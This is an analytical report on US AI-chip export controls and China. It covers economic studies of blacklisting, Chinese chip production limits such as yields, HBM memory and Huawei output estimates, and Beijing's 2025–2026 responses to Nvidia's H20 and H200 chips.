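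Domestic chips now make up more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still leads in frontier training, the most demanding work, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Several recent smuggling cases suggest that some Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips enough to break the law.

### What economists have measured

Market shares show that demand moved, but not what would have happened without the controls. Economists usually approach that question by comparing two sets of firms:

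effect of a control = change among affected firms − change among similar unaffected firms

The method works only if both groups would have changed by about the same amount without the controls. This condition is hard to meet here, because BIS deliberately targets important firms and products.

The best evidence on supplier choice comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They used supply-chain records to follow American suppliers for three years after BIS blacklisted one of their Chinese customers, and also followed the blacklisted firms. The blacklisted firms lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. They also seem to have bought more from other countries. For example, ASML sold lithography machines to targeted Chinese firms for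 several years before the Dutch government restricted the trade.

The American suppliers reduced their business with Chinese customers more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and they formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further controls, or feared that these customers would resell goods to blacklisted firms. A rule can therefore push buyers towards domestic products even when they are content with the rule, because sellers decide the risk of supplying them is too high.

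The suppliers did not find new customers elsewhere within those three years. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent, their workforce by 6.6 per cent, and their combined market value by about $130 billion. It is less certain that lost sales will also leave American research short of money, as critics of export controls often argue, since capital spending did not fall significantly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also cites a study of thirty firms by Andreas Schumacher for CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found no harm to innovation from the semiconductor controls.

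*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually good comparison to study research in China. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, but it dropped 18 of them from the final rule in 2007. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent of their earlier average. Its imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other countries did not fill the gap.

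The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patent applications in the restricted technologies as before. These increases grew over time. The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose which goods to drop partly according to whether other countries sold them, so firms in the comparison group may have had less reason to innovate because they could buy elsewhere. Patent applications are also better evidence of effort than of success, and most of the 2007 goods were easier to imitate than an advanced AI chip.

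Studies of the Entity List, the main BIS blacklist of foreign firms, have produced conflicting results on patents. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's stock markets from 2017 to 2022, found that being added to the list significantly increased both patent applications and research spending. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared blacklisted firms with similar firms not on the list and found that the blacklisted firms had 9.9 per cent fewer patents, or 14.0 per cent fewer after adjusting for quality.

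The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Lost access to foreign knowledge could explain this, which would fit the finding in *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) that American patent filings in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in technologies that Washington restricted, relative to other fields. Firms that had never worked with American inventors lost less and had more reason to develop their own technology. Studies with different samples could therefore find different averages, especially if one counts every patent and another weights each by its quality.

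Cao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found gains among upstream Chinese firms, whose technology the affected firms draw on, although the World Bank's estimate of the gain is modest. The blacklisted firms themselves shrank, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), which compared the accounts of blacklisted and non-blacklisted firms from 2012 to 2024. Blacklisting cut revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent, but had no significant effect on solvency. The true damage may be smaller, because a blacklisted firm can move business to a new company that the data do not link to it.

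The AI chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon gain customers when Chinese companies can no longer buy Nvidia's best chips, but both chipmakers are also on the Entity List, which restricts their own access to foreign technology. Cambricon's revenue slipped from 729 million yuan in 2022 to 709 million in 2023, after BIS added it to the list, and rose sharply only later. None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2022 chip controls, because those controls apply to every buyer in China and leave no unaffected Chinese firms for comparison.

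### Did the controls cause the shift?

China's government set out to build a domestic chip industry well before Washington restricted AI chips. In 2014 it published a national plan for integrated circuits and created its first chip fund, with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy issued in 2015, set targets for replacing foreign components. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019, the year Washington first blacklisted the company, and by 2020 Alibaba and Baidu had AI chips too. On this evidence, the controls mainly slowed an effort that was already under way, by denying Chinese firms chipmaking machines and access to foreign factories.

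Others argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market that Beijing had been unable to create. Huang says Nvidia still had about 95 per cent of the market eight years after the 2014 plan. Even if the true share was somewhat lower, subsidies had not persuaded Chinese internet companies to give up the better product. CSIS researchers cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* warn of "design-out", in which Chinese firms remove American parts from their products, and say this weakens export controls as a long-term barrier.

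Nvidia's dominance in 2022 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had already damaged its main Chinese rival, Huawei. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 chips, and new American rules in 2020 forced it to stop supplying the company. With continued access to TSMC's newer processes, Huawei might have taken customers from Nvidia sooner, even without the protection from competition that later American export controls gave it.

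The evidence from after 2022 also leaves it unclear how much of the shift the controls caused. Nvidia still sold more than half of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, three years into the controls, because Washington kept allowing it to sell weaker versions. Its share fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, after BIS had tightened the H20 rules and relaxed them again, and while Beijing was discouraging purchases. IDC's report cites American restrictions that limited Nvidia's supply. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) also cites Beijing's promotion of local chips and its import approvals. Nobody has separated the effects of the two governments' policies, and doing so would be hard because each government was reacting to the other.

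The controls probably sped up the shift in demand to domestic chips. Private companies that had preferred Nvidia had to test domestic chips and pay to convert their software, and the orders that followed gave Huawei and Cambricon revenue and experience. Having a tolerable substitute probably also made it easier for Beijing to turn away foreign chips in 2025. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency". But given Beijing's long-standing plans, Nvidia was unlikely to keep its 95 per cent market share permanently, even with open trade.

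The controls also changed where Chinese chips are made. If Huawei had kept its access to TSMC, many of the chips replacing Nvidia's would have come from factories in Taiwan, where an outsider could in principle count them. The ban on using foreign factories may therefore matter more for chip-based verification than Nvidia's loss of customers.

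## How many AI chips China can make

Chinese orders for domestic AI chips exceed what the factories can make. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told journalists in September 2026 that the company ships every AI chip it makes and that the question now is how many it can supply, according to 虎嗅网's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线* (2026). Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that Huawei also shelved a wider launch abroad that month because demand at home exceeded supply. In the interview in 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, said he expects six or seven Chinese labs to train frontier models over the next two years and put the size of a suitable cluster at about 200,000 chips. If each lab built one, they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips in total, close to Huawei's output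 for a year.

To finish a chip, a company needs logic dies, a set of memory and a slot on a packaging line. Whichever runs out first caps output:

chips made = the smallest of (chips ordered, chips the dies allow, chips the memory allows, chips the packaging lines allow)

Suppose customers order 3 million chips, and there are enough dies for 4 million, packaging for 2 million and memory for 1.5 million (all invented numbers). Factories will finish 1.5 million chips, because memory is the scarcest part. Another 500,000 orders would not raise output, but memory for another 300,000 chips would raise it by 300,000.

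### Logic dies and the yield problem

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces most of the country's AI logic dies on 7-nanometre-class processes. It has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it prints the finest circuits in several overlapping passes, which is slow and gives more chances for error. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei chip. TSMC takes about three months for similar processes.

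TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) puts the yield, or share of dies that work, at only around 20 per cent for SMIC's newest processes, N+3 and N+4. Most Chinese designers therefore compete for capacity on the older N+2 process. SMIC has trouble adding capacity there because export controls limit its imports of machines and spare parts.

Large dies suffer most from poor yield. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a bigger die is more likely to catch one. If D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die, then

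yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

In an example from Epoch AI, if a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip yields 70 per cent, the formula implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that density to the dies of two Huawei AI chips, the Ascend 910C (2025) and the Ascend 950 (2026), which have two dies each.

| | 910C die, 665 mm² | 950 die, 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Average defects per die | 1.73 | 1.04 |
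| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer, ignoring the edges | 106 | 176 |
| Good dies | 19 | 62 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 9 | 31 |

Making the die 40 per cent smaller doubles the yield and gives more than three times as many chips per wafer, though each chip has less silicon to compute with. This is probably why Huawei shrank the die when it moved from TSMC to SMIC. The true defect density is unknown. If TrendForce's 20 per cent yield applies to the 950's die, the density is about 0.40 defects per square centimetre, and a 665 mm² die would yield 7 per cent. The formula also doesn't count dies that makers rescue by switching off the faulty part.

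Even with poor yields, SMIC can probably make more dies than China's AI chipmakers can use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A third of those wafers, at 31 chips each, would supply dies for more than 7 million chips a year, or about 4 million at a 20 per cent yield. But phone chips also need these wafers, and estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase capacity fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of only 20,000.

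### Memory, packaging and software

High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Many current AI chips use a type called HBM3E. Only 20 to 30 per cent of the HBM3E made by CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, is usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT still planned to start limited production by the end of 2026 because Chinese chip designers have so few alternatives.

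Stacking helps explain the low yield. In a simple model, an eight-layer stack works only if all eight layers do. If each layer has an 85 per cent chance of being good, 27 per cent of stacks work (0.85⁸). If the chance is about 96 per cent, roughly 70 per cent of stacks work. CXMT may therefore need only a modest improvement in each layer to catch up on yield, but the last few percentage points are usually the hardest to gain.

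Foreign memory has filled the gap so far. The US announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. That is more than half of a stockpile of 13 million, which was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They also point out that when China asked the US to relax controls during trade talks, it brought up memory but did not mention lithography machines or access to TSMC. This is good evidence that Chinese officials thought memory was the bottleneck.

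Packaging is a smaller problem. China has large, experienced packaging firms, but joining two big dies and several memory stacks is difficult, and a failed package wastes all the good parts inside it. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of packages succeed. At that rate, a company would need 250 good dies and 125 sets of memory to finish 100 two-die chips. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, however, lists advanced packaging alongside logic and memory as severely constrained.

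Software affects how much work China's AI chips can do, though not how many it can make. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Chinese labs have since completed large training runs on domestic chips, and Liao argues that new programming languages for AI are closing the gap with Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's software could improve quickly if more labs use it and report its faults. Orders for domestic chips could therefore improve the software sooner than they increase production.

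### Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output

Epoch AI's 2026 study estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, then works out which chips can use that memory and how many of them Huawei could complete.

| Chip made in 2026 | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
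| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips use the same logic dies. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic but puts less strain on memory. Huawei reserves its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which is better suited to training.

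Epoch AI estimates the stockpile by assuming that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million. Earlier production of two older chips used up about 7.6 million, including those lost in failed packages. At eight stacks per chip, and with one package in five failing, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 would be enough for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI infers the smuggled amounts from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls this part of the estimate highly speculative.

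The total is 1.5 million chips, or 0.88 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of the study's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. A third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory. They provide more than 40 per cent of its computing capacity because the 910C, which uses foreign memory, does more arithmetic than the 950. Huawei will find that capacity hard to replace when the stockpile of foreign memory runs out, which Epoch AI expects in 2026.

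Even the domestic part may be too high for 2026. Huawei's systems with the 950DT were still in testing in September, and in late November *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. The estimate of 240,000 also depends heavily on two assumptions about timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's planned capacity in December, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Without these assumptions, the estimate would be four times as high.

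For later years, Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to this memory at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's output at first and 65 per cent by 2028. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

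Comparing the 2028 figure with 0.88 million understates growth because the two numbers cover different chips. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 amount to only about 0.12 million H100-equivalents, so this part of Huawei's output would grow roughly eightfold in two years. The 2028 figure may be too low because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. It would be too high if logic dies or packaging ran short before memory did.

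Smuggling memory would raise Huawei's output but still leave it far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

By then memory would matter less because the chips themselves would be further behind:

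| Nvidia's lead over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing capacity per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing capacity | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The total is the product of the two rows above it. More memory would shrink Nvidia's lead, but weaker chips would cancel much of the gain. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output would be larger relative to Nvidia's, at 3.2 per cent in 2028.

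Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that China processes 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some published forecasts, and uses 30 per cent of them for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, 14 to 20 times its total output in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028, leaving China far behind the United States, but the growth may matter more to a treaty inspector than the gap.

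### Why other forecasts are higher

SemiAnalysis is optimistic about Chinese logic dies and pessimistic about memory. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory is very close to theirs, but it is weak confirmation because both rely on SemiAnalysis's research. The main difference is the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues thought such memory was unsuitable for leading models and expected fewer than a million Huawei chips without more foreign HBM. Huawei used it anyway and got more chips, though less versatile ones.

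Bernstein analysts expect China's shortage of AI chips to end by 2028, according to a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. They forecast that Chinese companies will be able to supply chips worth $19 billion in 2026, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, when Chinese demand would be $88 billion.

The Bernstein and Epoch AI estimates conflict less than they appear to. Bernstein compares Chinese supply with what Chinese buyers will spend, while Epoch AI compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide. China could meet its own buyers' demand and still make a small fraction of the world's computing capacity. Measuring supply in dollars also makes it look larger when prices rise.

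The forecasts disagree about what limits production. In an earlier report, Bernstein analysts named factory capacity for logic dies and packaging as the likely bottlenecks in 2025, and expected rapid growth in 7-nanometre production to end the shortage by 2027. If memory is the real limit, the extra logic dies would go unused. The later forecast puts the end of the shortage in 2028, and Xu does not expect worldwide supply and demand to balance until around 2029, perhaps later in China. Xu knows Huawei's orders better than outside analysts do, but a supplier short of chips may also want customers to order early.

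Huawei has set more ambitious goals for chip performance than for the number of chips it will make. In September it moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, while admitting that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It now promises a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Somala and Bye took the faster plan into account in their summary of the Epoch AI study and still expected Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 (2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Huawei's gains would come partly from larger packages, which are harder to make, and partly from less precise arithmetic, which allows more calculations on the same silicon.

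### Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon

Huawei's Chinese rivals are much smaller. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, with Huawei supplying over half. IDC's market shares imply that in the first half of the year Alibaba's T-Head supplied about 140,000 chips, Cambricon 100,000, Baidu's Kunlunxin 80,000 and Hygon 60,000.

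Cambricon's production target is well above its expected supply. 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* cites a target of 500,000 chips in 2026, up from a Goldman Sachs estimate of 142,000 in 2025. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get only 300,000 to 350,000 from SMIC. IDC's count for the first half suggests a pace of about 200,000 a year. Popa reports that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as supply tightened.

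Cambricon, T-Head and Kunlunxin need many of the same parts as Huawei, so their output does not simply add to Huawei's. All three use SMIC's N+2 process. T-Head and Cambricon are also testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*. While CXMT's output is fixed, every stack it sells to Cambricon is one Huawei can't buy. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to Cambricon may only be taking memory that another Chinese buyer would have used.

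### What extra orders do, and when

When factories already sell everything they make, new orders raise prices first. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. Higher memory prices explain at least part of these increases, so they don't cleanly measure demand for the chips, although memory is expensive partly because so many chipmakers want it.

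Higher prices then attract investment. In July 2026 CXMT was preparing to raise $4.3 billion on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). Such investment can pay for new production lines, but it adds little to output in the year it arrives.

Higher demand can lead to a few more AI chips in the meantime. Buyers can pay smugglers more, and Popa reports that memory from unofficial channels already costs several times the normal price. SMIC can shift capacity from phone chips to AI chips, and CXMT can move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. Switching to HBM is expensive for CXMT because it is having a record year selling ordinary memory and, at current yields, would have to discard most of the HBM it made.

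Published times give a rough idea of how long larger increases take:

| Way to make more chips | Evidence | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start more wafers on working lines | Five months from memory wafer to AI chip; eight months for SMIC's logic | 5 to 8 months |
| Bring a new type of memory into volume production | CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026 and plans to expand in 2027 | 1 to 2 years |
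| Add factory capacity | SMIC's fivefold expansion takes two years, plus eight months to make the chips | Almost 3 years |

The estimates assume no setbacks, but CXMT has often fallen behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* describes a delay in making ordinary computer memory, with yields just above 50 per cent. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT also delayed HBM3, an older generation of HBM, to the second half of 2026. China's third national chip fund had invested $2 billion in CXMT by September 2025, but more than a year later no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

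An order placed today would therefore probably add few chips for at least a year, and its full effect could take about three. The delay could be shorter if companies invest as soon as they expect a new American rule, before orders arrive. The delay also depends on the shortage lasting. Bernstein expects Chinese supply to catch up with demand in 2028, just after the Chip Security Act's location requirement could take effect, around the end of 2027. If Bernstein is right, factories would soon have room for customers who left Nvidia and could serve them within months. On Epoch AI's figures, Chinese output in 2028 would still be so small that most of those customers would have to wait.

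## China's 2025 summons of Nvidia over the H20 chip, and what followed

In the summer of 2025, Beijing began to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for them, even though they were short of AI chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, and cited American proposals to track exported chips. The episode is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a chip security mandate would drive buyers away, but it is imperfect because the mandate was only a bill and Beijing had several other reasons to turn against the H20.

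### From the April ban to the July summons

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. The government reversed its position in mid-July and promised to grant licences. Chinese demand looked so strong that Nvidia's existing inventory would not be enough, and the company ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by Deutsche Welle.

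Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, explained the reversal on CNBC on 15 July. He called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, played down the chip and presented its sale as a way to hold back Huawei. China's commerce ministry denied that it had asked for the reversal.

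The Financial Times reported in August, citing anonymous sources, that some of China's senior leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that within days regulators informally told large technology companies to stop placing H20 orders. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) is consistent with this account. It reported on 12 August that authorities had been sending companies such notices for the past few weeks, but those dates are too vague to confirm that the guidance came before the summons.

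Two official documents then put backdoors and tracking in the news. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors. It said manufacturers could use them to turn on cameras or collect data remotely, and that people in sensitive posts could avoid the risk by using domestic chips and operating systems. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. A wary reader could easily take "existing" to mean that chips already on sale had such features.

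### The notice and its legal basis

China's cyberspace regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks in the H20 chip and submit supporting documents. Its notice of 31 July, reported in Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), said that American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. It also said that American AI experts had disclosed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) links the summons to the tracking proposal that Representative Bill Foster had made in May and to the AI Action Plan.

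Neither point shows that the H20 contained a tracker. If lawmakers are calling for a feature, chips probably don't have it as standard, and a technology can be mature without being in a particular product. But the point about maturity had some basis, since Foster had said much the same to Reuters. Nvidia's later Fleet Intelligence software also works on Hopper chips, the family that includes the H20, though Nvidia says the software cannot disable them.

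The regulator relied on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each allows officials to summon a company's representatives when they discover significant security risks, and requires the company to address those risks. Such a summons is called a *yuetan* (约谈), or official interview, and Geopolitechs explains that Chinese law does not normally treat it as a penalty. The fines that could follow are small. A company that refuses to fix a security defect in its product, or to warn users about it, would pay at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), less than the price of two B300s.

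The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review, which is a separate procedure. If a product fails, operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, must stop buying it. Private companies may also avoid it for fear that the ban will extend to them. The notice did not mention a review, but Geopolitechs thought one was likely if the United States kept pushing for location checks and Nvidia failed to convince the regulator.

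No such review appears to have followed, and the regulator does not appear to have published any result of its inquiry. In a quarterly report filed in August 2026, more than a year after the summons, Nvidia wrote that it had responded publicly and would answer any follow-up questions, but it mentioned no finding. The Chinese government has therefore neither shown that the H20 had a backdoor nor ruled one out.

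### Nvidia's denial and the hidden trackers

Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons, saying its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, opposing backdoors and kill switches. Reber contrasted a built-in kill switch with the functions for finding or wiping a lost phone, which the owner controls and chooses to use.

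Reber was writing for Washington as much as for Beijing, since he criticised American policymakers who wanted hardware that could disable chips remotely. To reassure Chinese customers, Nvidia had to oppose ideas circulating in Congress, and a new law could make its assurances out of date.

On 13 August Reuters reported that US authorities had placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Investigators hid the trackers in packaging and sometimes inside the servers, including Dell and Super Micro machines with Nvidia or AMD chips. US agents have used the same tactic in other export cases for decades.

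These trackers were separate devices that investigators used on suspicious shipments, not functions of the chips, so they are not evidence against the H20, which Nvidia was trying to sell openly under licence. The summons also came two weeks before the Reuters report, so the report could not have prompted it. But the report did make it more reasonable to suspect that American officials tamper with exported hardware. Nvidia's statement could not dispel that suspicion, because the company can vouch for the design of its chips but not for what a government agent adds to a server in transit.

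### One chip after another

Chinese officials kept up the pressure on buyers in August. Bloomberg reported that the notices were strongest about government and national security work by state enterprises or private companies. Officials also called in Tencent and ByteDance to ask why they were buying H20s and raised concerns about information risks, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy*. They did not order either company to stop. Four people told Reuters that demand for Nvidia's chips remained strong because domestic rivals such as Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough. Three others, who worked in engineering at Chinese technology firms, said Nvidia's chips performed better than domestic ones.

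Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July (Fortune, 2025), but the American ban was in force for most of that time. The next quarter is more revealing because Washington began granting licences in August. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that H20 revenue could reach $5 billion that quarter if political problems eased. Large orders never arrived, which Kress blamed on geopolitical issues and growing competition in China (*Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025).

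By then Beijing had moved on to another chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia designed this workstation processor, which can also be used for AI, to stay below the American export limits. In mid-September the Cyberspace Administration told companies including Alibaba to stop testing it and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Financial Times first reported that the order covered all Nvidia's AI chips, but Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) notes that the newspaper later removed the word "all".

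This order went further than the H20 guidance, as The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* points out, but the regulator did not publicly allege a backdoor in the RTX Pro 6000D. The Financial Times reported that the regulator acted because officials had concluded that domestic chips were now about as good as the ones Nvidia could sell in China, or better. Officials reached that conclusion after asking Chinese chipmakers how their products compared.

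Refusing the RTX Pro 6000D also meant giving up little. The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* describes demand as tepid, although several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to produce about 1.5 million in the second half of the year.

China's antitrust regulator was pursuing a separate case against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. In a preliminary finding on 15 September, it concluded that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them degraded chips to comply with US export controls. Within days of this finding, another Chinese regulator was telling companies not to buy such chips. The antitrust case shows that Beijing could publish a finding against Nvidia when it wanted to.

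### The H200 in 2026

The H200 was harder to refuse than the H20 because it was roughly six times as powerful, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Under the formal rules that followed in January, a third party had to test the chips in the United States before shipment, and the government collected its share as a 25 per cent tariff (TechBriefly, 2026). Sending the chips through the United States offered little reassurance to anyone in Beijing who worried about tampering.

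At the end of February, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia announced its first small licence a day later. By March it had licences for many customers and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). But in mid-May, with about ten Chinese companies licensed, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that nothing had shipped and attributed the delay to export rules and Beijing's security concerns.

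Beijing then let in a limited number of H200s. In July, according to The Information, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some to train models, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that the first deliveries reached the two companies in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

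By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, a tenth of that maximum. Two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, said another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. If the Hong Kong figure is right, most of those chips had probably not yet appeared in Nvidia's reported sales.

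On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. The day before Kress's announcement, Washington had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted there, thinks Beijing had been refusing most deliveries because it would rather build demand for its own chips.

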